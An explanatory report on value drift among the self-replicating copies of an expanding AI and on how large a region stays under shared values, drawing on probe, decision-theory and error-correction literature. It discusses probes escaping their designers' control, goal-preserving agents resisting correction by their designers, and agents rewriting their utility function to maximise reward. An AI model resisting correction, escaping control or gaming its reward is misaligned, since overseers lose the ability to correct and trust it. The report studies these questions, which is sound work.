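# Value divergence among the copies of an expanding agent, and the size of the regions they control

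## The question: an agent that spreads by copying itself

An agent that spreads by copying itself sends duplicates of its program to distant places, where each duplicate gathers material and builds more duplicates. Astronomers and engineers have mostly discussed such agents as self-replicating space probes, or von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself. Once apart, the duplicates may develop values that differ from each other's and from those of the agent that made them, which is called value divergence. If that happens, many agents with different values may end up controlling the space that the original agent set out to fill.

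### An AI that sends copies to nearby stars

Suppose an artificial intelligence runs on machines around one star and can reach others. It wants to build observatories out of the asteroids and comets it finds, and to leave part of every planetary system as it was. It gives these two aims equal weight, so it uses half of the loose material around its star and spares the rest. It then sends copies of itself at a tenth of the speed of light to several stars about ten light years away. Each copy arrives after about a hundred years, starts mining, builds its observatories and launches more copies towards stars further out.

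These figures are illustrative, though the speed is a common assumption. Bjørk (2007) used it in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* to simulate a search of the Milky Way. The physicist Frank Tipler, the best-known advocate of self-replicating probes, assumed a much lower speed of about thirty kilometres a second, which would make the same trip take some 100,000 years. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (Physics Today, 1982), an exchange with his critics, he also argued that a probe should head for asteroids and comets, because planetary surfaces are too unpredictable to plan a landing on and small bodies probably orbit every star.

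The aims in the example favour expansion, since more stars mean more observatories, and most other aims would too. Another star offers matter, energy and room, which help with nearly anything an agent might want more of, whether scientific knowledge, happy lives or protection from rivals. Tipler argued that a probe opens the entire resources of a planetary system to whoever controls it, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines. Even an agent that wants only to go on existing has a reason to leave, because its star will eventually die. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) treats escape from a dying star as the most obvious motive for an ancient species, and adds military intelligence and the growth of knowledge. Because the probes copy themselves, the sender has to build only a few, and the rest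 of the spread happens "with no further expense to the original species" (Tipler, quoted on Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight).

But an agent has little reason to expand if it can achieve its aim at home, or if it cares much more about this century than about later ones. Frank Drake, a radio astronomer and a founder of the search for alien signals, made the second point in Physics Today. He thought it implausible that anyone would spend heavily on something that might or might not bring a return 100,000 years later, and he estimated that launching one fast probe would take about a century of American energy production. Tipler replied that Drake had overstated the energy needed to reach that speed by two or three orders of magnitude. The doubt about patience is harder to answer with engineering. It applies less to a program that does not age than to people with budgets and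 careers, but a program could also discount the future steeply. So the claim that almost any goal leads to expansion holds for goals that are open-ended and patient, and for agents with the resources for a first launch.

### Why the origin has to delegate

Once the copies have left, the AI cannot steer them, because signals travel no faster than light. If a copy ten light years away reports a problem, the reply reaches it at least twenty years after the problem arose. For a copy on the far side of the Milky Way, the wait is tens of thousands of years or more. Tipler expected the senders to stay in control and to instruct their machines by radio, for example to build the latest devices. The senders could transmit a blueprint that way, but the delay would keep them from supervising the copies, and only a copy's own program makes it carry out an order.

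The copy must therefore decide for itself, often about things that nobody foresaw. The engineering difficulties Drake listed include surveying an unknown system on approach, choosing a body to land on, and running an extraction plant that can work with whatever is there. A short list of fixed rules cannot handle these tasks. Ellery accepts that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI to function at all, but says that its designers must also constrain its broader capacity to do harm. These requirements are in tension, because the judgement that lets a copy deal with an unfamiliar planetary system would also let it pursue goals of its own.

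An agent that sends a copy of itself doesn't have to spell out everything it wants to a servant with different interests, because the copy already wants the same things. But copying secures this loyalty only at the moment of departure, and the origin needs the copy to keep wanting those things for the next thousand years.

### The terms, and two separate questions

The AI that starts the expansion is the *origin*, and other agents' values are compared with its values. A *copy* is an agent that begins with the same program and values as the one that made it. A *successor* is any agent descended from the origin, whether copied exactly or redesigned. The machines that reach the first ring of stars are both copies and successors. If one of them designs a new kind of mind, better suited to a dim red star, that mind is a successor but not a copy.

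*Value drift* is change over time in an agent's ultimate aims, as distinct from its beliefs. If a copy stops building observatories because it has found that dust blocks the view, only its beliefs have changed, and it would start again if the dust cleared. But if it comes to think that half is too much to take from any system, and would still think so if it and the origin shared all their information, its values have drifted.

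*Tolerance* is the distance in values beyond which one agent counts another as misaligned with it. In the example, an agent's values are represented by the percentage of loose material that it thinks right to use. The origin stands at 50. If its tolerance is 10 points, it counts a copy at 57 as aligned and a copy at 65 as misaligned. Real values would need many such numbers, and an agent might tolerate larger differences in some than in others. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) suggest nearly the same idea in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*. For a probe to recognise its own kind, they suggest defining "self" as a neighbourhood in the space of possible designs, so that a small mutation remains acceptable.

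A *region* is a connected volume of space governed by agents whose values stay within tolerance of one another. Two copies can each be within tolerance of the origin but not of each other. If the origin is at 50 and every agent has a tolerance of 10, neighbouring copies that drift to 42 and 58 are each 8 points from the origin, so the origin counts both as aligned. But they are 16 points apart, so each counts the other as misaligned. The origin's system could share a region with either copy's system, but no single region can hold all three. Copies can also drift out of the origin's tolerance and still agree with each other. Two copies at 64 and 66, for example, differ by only 2 points and could share a region that excludes the origin.

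We can compare each successor with the origin to find out whether the origin gets what it wanted, or compare neighbours to find out where borders might run. Comparing neighbours remains useful even if the origin no longer exists. This could happen, since probes can carry on with their mission after the society that sent them has died, as Wiley (2011) observes in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*.

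The subject then divides into two questions: how soon a copy becomes misaligned, and how large a volume stays under one set of values. The first depends mostly on what the copy learns, how it guards its program against errors and whether its aims refer to itself. The second depends on all of these and on other things, such as how fast the frontier moves and whether distant copies can compare values and correct each other. If a copy takes a million years to become misaligned, an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light covers 100,000 light years in that time, roughly the width of the Milky Way. If it takes a thousand years, the expansion covers a hundred light years. But a short time does not by itself produce small territories, because copies that disagree might share the same space without fighting over it, or might find that none of them can keep the others out.

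### How the worry arose

The scientist J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested that such machines could carry messages between civilisations, reproducing each time they travelled a set distance so that the sphere of machines moving out from the home planet would have a constant density. Tipler's 1980 proposal attracted more attention than either. He argued that any species interested in interstellar communication would eventually build self-replicating probes, that these would fill the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, and that their absence from the solar system shows that no such species exists.

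Tipler himself raised the machines' loyalty as a complication in this argument about aliens. In a passage that Bjørk cites, he conceded that the program would need such high intelligence that it might "go into business for itself", escape its designers' control, and even see them as competitors for the same resources. Tipler also offered a safeguard against mutation. According to Wiley, he argued that engineers, who have the foresight that evolution lacks, could build in restrictions so deep that a wrongly copied probe would never start working. This is a good answer to copying errors, but it does less to stop a correctly copied probe from reconsidering its plans after ten thousand years alone, which seems to be what going into business for itself would involve.

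Two of the letters that Physics Today printed in March 1982 come very close to the questions about time and space. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the probes would sooner or later cannibalise one another, because another probe is a richer source of material than raw rock. They thought the only real question was how long the probes' mechanism for recognising their siblings would take to break down, but they offered no estimate. They argued from thermodynamics that an infallible self-repairing system would need infinite energy. That argument rules out perfection but does not show that failure comes soon.

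Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that cosmic rays would alter the machines and that some might malfunction and change their motivations. He thought a prudent society would keep its machines nearby, which he guessed to mean within a few hundred parsecs, and that the Galaxy might hold thousands of such "spheres of self-interest" with little overlap. A parsec is about 3.26 light years, so a signal to a probe 300 parsecs away and back would take nearly 2,000 years. Benford did not derive his figure from a mutation rate or a signal delay. His spheres are also limits that a society sets on its machines in advance, whereas a region in this report is whatever remains in agreement after the machines have spread.

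In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, since a mutation might lead them to destroy the home world or multiply without limit. According to Ellery's summary, they estimated that the probes would consume the Galaxy within about 150 generations, reach some 10^47 in number and then turn on each other. Ellery considers this unwarranted, because biological extinctions show that replication can stop, and designers could combine error correction with a cap on the number of generations. However, a cap would also limit the territory the probes could reach. In the running example, where each generation moves ten light years outwards, a cap of twenty generations would end the expansion 200 light years from home.

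Wiley rejects the objection more sweepingly. He argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if one of its offspring were dangerously abnormal. If we cannot imagine the runaway scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, he says, we should not believe it of probes either. This test works fairly well against mindless multiplication, but it makes value drift more plausible, because we would expect even wise humans to grow apart if they were scattered across the stars for thousands of years. In the same paper, Wiley himself expects the values and beliefs of colonies to change over time.

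That remark concerns a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, in which each new colony is one of two kinds: those that found further colonies and those that do not. If too few are of the first kind, the settlements that have stopped expanding form a shell and the expansion ends. Wiley added a small chance that a colony switches from one kind to the other. In his simulation, settlement then got past the shell and eventually reached every site. Here a change in values affects how much space gets filled, which is unusual in this literature. But the model tracks a single yes-or-no preference and does not represent whether the colonies agree about anything else.

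According to Wiley, Chyba and Hand argued in a 2005 review of astrobiology that some mutant probes would stop exploring and hunt the others, and that a whole food web might form and keep the machines busy in one corner of the Galaxy. Wiley answers that a hunter that starts behind the frontier and must stop to replicate could hardly catch probes moving away at full speed. He grants that predators could leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars beyond the place where they arose, and that enough separate outbreaks around the home world could enclose the expansion. But he thinks so many outbreaks are unlikely, given how reliably engineers can copy data. Chen, Ni and Ong studied the population dynamics and found that predation may cause the number of probes to rise and fall in repeating cycles instead of growing exponentially.

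Predation is an extreme outcome, and milder ones have had much less attention. A copy that would use 65 per cent of its asteroids where the origin would use 50 has no need to prey on others. It may keep building, launching copies and answering radio messages while a growing volume of space goes to a purpose the origin would not have chosen.

### A subject without a theory of its own

No single theory relates value drift among the copies to the size of the territory they control. The literature on self-replicating probes is mostly about whether the machines would fill the Galaxy, and it treats changes in them as mutations that might prevent this. Benford's guess of a few hundred parsecs is the closest it comes to estimating how large a region one society's machines could safely occupy.

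The missing pieces have to come from other fields. Research on AI agents bears on whether a system keeps its goals while it learns. Population geneticists have worked out how separated populations diverge and how much exchange between them prevents it, and political economists have studied how large a territory one government can hold together. Work on lock-in, the fixing of a civilisation's values for a very long time, covers the case in which drift nearly stops. None of this research was about copies of one mind at different stars, so applying it requires assumptions about how quickly such a mind would change, a rate nobody has measured because no such agent exists.

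## Why identical copies come to want different things

Two copies can leave the origin with the same program and still end up with different aims. If their goal refers to whoever holds it, their aims differ from the start. Other differences develop over time through copying errors, what each copy learns, deliberate redesign, gaps in the original goal, or a change in the origin after the copies have left. A careful agent would try hard to prevent some of these differences and might never notice others.

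### Goals that refer to their holder

An *indexical goal* refers to the agent that has it, much as the word "I" refers to a different person depending on who speaks. Suppose two copies reach the same star and find enough spare parts to repair only one of them. If each simply wants observatories to exist, they can agree to give the parts to whichever machine will build more. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. But if each copy wants "that I survive", they want different outcomes, because each wants the parts for itself.

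Philosophers call a thinker's reference to itself as "me" *de se*, or "of oneself". According to *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, an essay on goals that involve the self, this "me" refers to whichever body the thinker controls, and the agent can't look it up and replace it with a name. Even if the goal "that I survive" is copied perfectly, the copy's goal is about a different machine, so more accurate copying can't remove the conflict between copies.

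Copies with the same indexical goal come into conflict only when they need the same thing. "Leave half of this system untouched" refers to a different system at each star, so two copies that each look after their own system have no reason to fight.

It is unclear whether an AI would have selfish goals of this kind. One argument that it would have them is based on pretraining, when a language model learns from a large body of text and picks up a persona. Commenting on this argument, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke says the same reasoning could just as well favour goals about the outside world. An origin that designs its own copies would have some choice over their goals, and would do better to give them goals about observatories than about themselves.

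### How a shared goal comes apart

Even a goal that refers to nobody in particular can change in transmission. A computer stores the origin's figure of 50 per cent as the binary number 110010. A single flipped digit can turn it into 58, which is within the origin's tolerance of 10 points, or 34, which is outside it. How often such faults survive depends on error correction.

Experience can change a copy's values even if its memory is flawless. One copy might find simple organisms under the ice of a comet and come to care more about leaving comets alone, while another might spend centuries watching comets break up on their own and come to care less. Such changes happen only if learning can alter a copy's ultimate aims as well as its beliefs, and their speed depends on how the copy learns.

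A copy that deliberately redesigns its successor may change the successor's values without meaning to. For example, a copy at a dim red star might have little power to spare, so it builds a successor with a simpler mind and tells it to keep building until it has a thousand observatories. The designer meant the number as a rough guide to how many would be useful, but the successor has no other aim, so it builds the thousandth observatory even when dust hides the whole sky.

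The original goal may also be ambiguous in a way that nobody noticed. A goal of sparing half of the loose material could mean half by mass or half by number. Around the origin's star, the asteroids were all of similar size, so both readings gave the same result. At another star, one giant body might hold 90 per cent of the mass. A copy that counts by number can dismantle the whole giant, while a copy that counts by mass has to spare a large part of it. Both readings fit everything the origin ever did, and neither copy's program has changed since launch.

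Finally, the origin may change while the copy stays the same. Suppose the origin thinks for ten thousand years and decides that 30 per cent is the right amount. A copy that has kept to 50 per cent now differs from the origin by 20 percentage points. The copy is still loyal to the values the origin had at launch, but the disagreement is as large as if the copy had changed instead.

### Telling values from beliefs

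Copies that act differently may differ only in their beliefs, in which case pooling all their information would end the disagreement. To apply this test, suppose there are two copies of a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example from AI safety. After a thousand years apart, one makes ordinary steel clips, the other makes loops of wire a millimetre across, which need far less steel, and each regards the other's output as waste.

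The two copies may disagree only about a fact. If both want objects that hold sheets of paper together, and the second wrongly believes that its loops can do this, a test report from the first should end the dispute. But suppose both know exactly what the loops can do, and the first counts something as a paperclip only if it holds paper, while the second counts anything of the right shape. Then their values differ, even though both would describe their goal in the same words, and no measurement will resolve their disagreement.

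A harder case arises if each copy aims at whatever the origin meant by "paperclip". The dispute then looks factual, and the origin's records might settle it. But if the origin never thought about clips too small for paper, the records contain no answer, and each copy has to extend the concept for itself. If the copies extend it differently and stand by the result, a question of fact has become a difference in values. The two readings of "half" could become a difference in values in the same way.

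Copies can share information about their experiences without sharing the effects of those experiences. A copy that grew attached to comets over centuries can receive a full record of another copy's life and still be attached to them.

Copies that agree on both values and facts can still work against each other. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that must choose between a red button and a green one. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Under one decision rule, an agent that expects its other self to press red will also press red, and so earns $5 instead of $10. Two copies that are out of contact could likewise end up with a worse result by their own values, even though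 those values had not changed.

### What counts as one agent

Whether an indexical goal gives the copies different aims depends on what "I" refers to. If it refers only to the machine doing the thinking, each copy has its own aim. If it refers to everything that runs this program, all the copies share the aim "that I survive", at least until one of them edits the program. A still broader "I" might include every successor of the origin, even redesigned ones.

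Biologists have a similar problem with Pando, a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. We can count it as thousands of trees or as a single organism. A cutting from Pando planted in another valley would have the same genes but no connection to the roots. Copies at different stars are like these cuttings because they share a program but can't exchange anything faster than light.

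*The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems conceive of themselves, claims that an AI's model of itself affects its behavior and that human ideas of selfhood often fit AIs badly. If so, an origin's copies might also come to disagree with it about what counts as "I".

Demski and colleagues offer a way to discuss loyalty without first deciding what counts as the same agent. Their basic unit is an *agent-moment*, an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition applies to an agent and its later self, and also to two machines at different stars. Tolerance, too, doesn't depend on whether we call the two one agent.

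### Why a rational agent protects its goals

An agent that wants observatories has a reason to go on wanting them, because it will probably build fewer if it stops. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The agent chooses the action whose expected results score highest by its present goals.
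2. Changing its goals is one of the actions open to it, and it can predict that it would then pursue the new goals.
3. A future in which it pursues other goals will nearly always score lower by its present ones.
4. So it leaves its goals alone and tries to stop anyone else from changing them.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to want.

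Omohundro lists three exceptions to the third step. One, a curiosity, is an agent whose goal concerns the contents of its own stored goal. Another arises when goals take up a lot of storage, since an agent may then delete the parts it never expects to use. A small probe bound for a lifeless system might drop the origin's rules about living planets, and its descendants would lack those rules if they later found a living planet. The last exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let others know about it to deter attack. Copies that feared their neighbours could change their values in this way to serve the values they already had.

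Hardship might also lead copies to change their goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals, and that a defeated one would rather keep only part of its goals than be destroyed.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and proved that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) that it will use at the next step. Their example is a chess program that earns rewards for winning and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

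A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A chess program of this kind might be able to replace its goal with one that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1, the replacement is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No way of playing chess can beat that, so the program rewrites its goal. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now even if it modifies itself. It therefore expects the change to make no difference and might make it by accident.

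Only a *realistic* agent reliably refuses to change its goal. It judges the change by its present goal and predicts that its altered self would choose different moves. A game-playing program altered to be satisfied with any result would win fewer games, so a realistic agent that wants to win leaves its goal as it is. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in the situations the agent actually reaches, any policy it later adopts will choose actions as good, by the original goal, as those the original policy would have chosen.

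The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so it applies mainly to redesign. A realistic agent has a motive to prevent copying faults and unwanted changes from experience, but it may be unable to. The theorem also doesn't help with indexical goals, because each copy will protect its own version, or with ambiguous goals, which can be preserved intact and still be ambiguous.

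Goal protection makes divergence worse when the origin has changed its mind. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who discover that they gave it the wrong goal and try to correct the mistake. A copy still at 50 would likewise resist an instruction to move to 30. The origin therefore has to choose, to some extent, between copies that keep their goals and copies that accept its later corrections.

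### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

To protect a goal over many generations, the agent must also judge which successors will keep it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then build others. They called these *tiling* agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct way to describe such an agent in formal logic runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

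Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that reasons in the same logical system. It can't check every future action, because the successor will meet situations that nobody foresaw. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, any standard system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. An agent that accepted the guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would be worthless. It could still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but each later successor would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

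Weaver (2013) explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that delegating is harder than acting alone. An agent that hands over control has to accept every judgement the other agent might ever make, rather than the single judgement it accepts when acting on advice.

A successor might be entirely loyal even though the origin cannot prove it in this way, so the obstacle does not show that successors will change their goals. It also gives no special reason to fear copying. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the same problem for an agent that trusts its own future self, so an origin that never copied itself would face it too. People often delegate responsibility without proof, and an origin might settle for strong evidence. But a proof would have been valuable, because over a chain of a million successors,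 small doubts about each one could add up.

Researchers have since found ways around parts of the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and it proposes two replacements that avoid this. Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their most realistic version, the agent does not know what it will do later but must know how good its best choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Each modification can also change only one of the agent's responses. They present the results as sketches, and the proofs fall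 well short of covering a redesigned mind at another star.

### How large a difference matters

If copies can't keep exactly the same values as the origin, the origin has to consider how much it loses when their values differ slightly from its own. *Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under strong optimisation, in which a capable agent searches an enormous range of options for the one its values rank highest. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a future steered by a slightly wrong version of human values might contain almost nothing that people care about.

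For example, suppose a copy's idea of an observatory is slightly loose, so that it includes any mirror that gathers light. If the copy works from the origin's blueprints, it builds the same telescopes the origin would. If it can invent its own designs, it will discover that thin foil gathers the most light per tonne, and it will fill the system with foil that observes nothing. The copy has the same values in both cases but more options in the second.

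There are good reasons to doubt that this happens in general. The familiar contrast between human values and paperclips exaggerates the problem because the two differ greatly. Two agents that both try to be honest might behave almost identically in most situations, even if one has a slightly odd idea of honesty. Powerful agents also may not optimise so hard. An agent might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a few asteroids and care little about the rest. Small differences could also disappear if the agents reach the same values after enough reflection, though that leaves open what happens if they don't.

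Fragility determines the tolerance, because the tolerance is the largest distance whose loss the origin will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that the origin's loss grows with the square of the distance between its values and a copy's. This is often a fair approximation for small differences, since a small step away from the best choice usually loses little. If a distance of 50 points loses everything, a distance of 10 points loses (10/50)², or 4 per cent, so an origin willing to lose 4 per cent has a tolerance of 10 points.

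If the values were ten times as fragile, a distance of 5 points would lose everything, and the same origin would have a tolerance of only 1 point. If copies' values wander at random, so that the average squared distance grows in proportion to time, they will typically reach that limit in a hundredth of the time they would take to reach one ten times as large.

The square rule fails for the copy that builds foil, because a small change in a concept loses almost everything at once. An origin could therefore tolerate considerable variation in the percentage of asteroids its copies use, but almost none in what they count as an observatory. It could tolerate more variation in the concept if it limited its copies to tested designs, but they would then be unable to build anything better.

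## Errors in copying, and how far they can be corrected

Copying can go wrong in the machines or in the program they carry. Engineers already know how to protect a program very well. But a probe also has to build mines, furnaces and chip factories at every star, and it is less clear how well it could keep those up to standard.

### Machines that build slightly worse machines

A probe that reproduces has to cut, weld, weigh and solder, all with limited accuracy. Its offspring comes out slightly wrong and must then do the same work with slightly wrong tools. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors build up until the probes can no longer reproduce, and that this explains why nobody has found one in the asteroid belt. He writes that this decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers.

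Kowald took the idea from cell biology. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which contain protein, so ribosomes build the next generation of ribosomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that a faulty ribosome could build still faultier ones. Later mathematical models showed two possible outcomes. If accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which is called an *error catastrophe*. If accuracy is above that level, as it normally is in living cells, the error rate settles at a steady value and the cell can carry on indefinitely.

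Kowald thinks that probes would operate below it, and he illustrates the result with what he calls a toy model. S is how well a probe functions, where 1 is perfect, and n is its generation:

S(n) = qⁿ

Here q is the share of function that survives each replication. The time T that a probe needs to build its successor grows as its function declines:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level at which replication stops altogether, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald lets each replication lose 5 per cent of function (q = 0.95) and puts the breakdown at 10 per cent (S_d = 0.1). He chooses k = 425 so that the first replication takes 500 years. Stars are five light years apart, and the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each trip takes another 500 years. His formulas then give these values:

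| Generation | Distance from home (light years) | Function | Years to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

The first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. Function drops below the breakdown level at the 45th generation, so the expansion never reaches 225 light years, a distance that perfect probes would cover in 45,000 years. Kowald concludes that the Galaxy may contain many civilisations, each surrounded by its own small sphere of probes.

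The size of the sphere depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent loss. With a loss of 1 per cent, the same formula gives about 229 generations and a radius of about 1,150 light years. To cross 100,000 light years, the probes would need to keep the loss to about 0.01 per cent. Kowald's sphere also differs from a region of shared values, because there are no probes beyond its edge. Every probe inside it has the original program and wants what its makers wanted.

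### Whether the decline has to happen

Kowald grants that a civilisation could build a probe that reproduces forever, but he argues that none would want to. Distant stars pose less of a military threat, and each new system adds fewer discoveries than the last. Even without errors, his probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, while he guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most. Stricter quality checks make copying more accurate, but they take time, need extra machinery and reject more parts. Builders who want results in their own lifetimes will therefore accept some inaccuracy, and Kowald thinks that their best design always falls below the critical level of accuracy.

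This argument, like Drake's doubt about patience, applies less to an AI that does not age. Suppose, for illustration, that careful work adds 100 years to each replication and fully prevents the decline. The careful probes are slower at first, but the careless ones take longer with every generation. By Kowald's formulas, the careful probes take the lead at the eighth star, 40 light years out, after about 8,800 years. Builders who live for 3,000 years might still prefer the careless design, but an origin that cares about the next million years would prefer the careful one.

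The model also omits repair, so each probe inherits all of its parent's defects and adds new ones. Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes would eliminate the catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration could keep manufacturing accurate over the generations. The codes don't address Kowald's errors, which are in the hardware, but the point about calibration is a good one. A probe can measure its parts against the wavelength of light emitted by a given kind of atom, which is the same at every star, instead of relying on its parent's worn gauges. Rough tools can also make more accurate ones. For example, machinists can produce flat plates by grinding three uneven ones against each other in pairs, since only flat surfaces fit together in all three pairings.

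Even a little repair would change Kowald's result. The accumulated loss can be measured as L = −ln S, so that successive losses add. In his model L rises by 0.051 per generation, and the probes fail when it reaches 2.3. If each probe also removed a fraction r of the loss it inherited, L would level off at 0.051/r. With r at a tenth, function would settle at about 60 per cent, each replication would take about 850 years, and the expansion would never stop. Removing slightly more than 2 per cent of the inherited loss would be enough to keep the probes from dying out, although they would reproduce very slowly.

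Nobody knows what r would be for a real probe. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), a design for a replicator, lists wear among the likely sources of error but gives no estimate, because wear depends on how the machine is built. So Kowald has identified a real engineering problem, but his model does not show that a patient and capable origin would fail to solve it.

### How long a text can survive copying

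The chemist Manfred Eigen studied a related problem in the early 1970s, which is now also called "error catastrophe". His work concerns the text that a replicator carries, whereas Kowald's model concerns the tools that do the copying. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) defines the *error threshold* as the maximum length of text that a self-replicating system can support, given its error rate.

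Suppose a molecule has N positions and each is copied wrongly with probability p. The chance that a copy has no errors is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. If the correct version reproduces σ times as fast as the faulty ones, it can hold its own only if σ × e^(−pN) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition in *Nonlinear aspects of astrobiological research* (2008):

pN < ln σ

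With an error rate of 1 per cent and ln σ equal to 1, the longest text that can survive has about 100 positions. This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, because early molecules were probably copied with many errors and would have needed error correction to grow long enough to encode it. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) explains that the shortest known code for an error-correcting enzyme is much longer than this limit of around 100 units.

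An origin doesn't face this puzzle, because it can give its first copy full error correction. If a program of 10¹² bits is copied with one error in every 10¹⁵ bits, the average number of errors per copy, pN, is 0.001. By Eigen's condition, the correct program would survive if it reproduced just over 0.1 per cent faster than the altered ones.

But a change in values doesn't have to slow reproduction. A copy that would use 65 per cent of its asteroids can build and launch probes at least as fast as one that would use 50. In that case σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and no error rate above zero meets the condition. Natural selection preserves the parts of a program that a probe needs to reproduce, but it may not preserve the rest. An origin that wants its values to survive has to arrange for the copies to check them.

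### Storing values for a billion years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case that such checking would work. It concerns institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that these institutions could preserve detailed values without losing any information, and that errors would be extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years.

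Writing preserves very little of what its authors thought. We have the text of the Bible, for example, but cannot find out what its authors would have said about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead. It could first train the mind on edge cases with the people whose values the mind is meant to represent, and later ask it about new ones.

Redundancy can keep the stored data intact. If the agent stores several versions and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of versions. More efficient codes also exist. Under certain assumptions, a theorem about noisy channels guarantees that a long enough message can be encoded with an arbitrarily small chance of error while making it longer by only a small constant factor.

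The mind must also run without errors, and von Neumann worked out how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The computer breaks a calculation into steps, runs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common answer. For a calculation of w operations, the number of times each step must be repeated grows only in proportion to the logarithm of w, so going from 10¹² operations to 10²⁴ doubles it.

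Forethought extends the argument to space. Colonies in distant galaxies could not communicate with one another, but with enough error correction each could keep the original values over the distances and times involved. Forethought calls the part about preserving information solid, but is somewhat less sure that an AI's values would stay the same as it learns.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the origin's values take up 10¹² bits and that copying gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong. Each copy then has one chance in a thousand of containing a new error, so a line of descent picks up about one error every 1,000 generations. If stars are ten light years apart, the line travels 10,000 light years in that time. Most single errors would probably do nothing noticeable, but a few could matter a great deal, such as a flipped bit that changes 50 to 34.

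The origin can do better by sending three separately copied versions and having the new probe take a majority vote on each bit. The vote is wrong only if at least two versions have the same bit wrong. There are three pairs of versions, so the chance of this for each bit is about 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)², or 3 × 10⁻³⁰. For the whole text, that is one error in about 3 × 10¹⁷ generations. At a hundred years per generation, this is about two billion times the age of the universe.

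An expansion has many lines of descent, and errors can arise in any of them. Wiley estimates that exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. Without the vote, about 100 million of these would introduce an error. With it, the chance of even one error among them is about one in three million.

A *checksum* is a short number calculated from the whole text, and almost any change to the text changes the number. The new probe recalculates it and compares the result with the original. If the checksum is 64 bits long, a random error has about one chance in 2 × 10¹⁹ of going unnoticed. The checksum doesn't show which bit is wrong, so a probe that finds an error has to fetch another version or not start. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to make every mutated probe stillborn, as Tipler wanted. However, the probe must compare its result with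 the origin's own number, because if its parent had changed the text and then recalculated the checksum, the parent's number would match the changed text.

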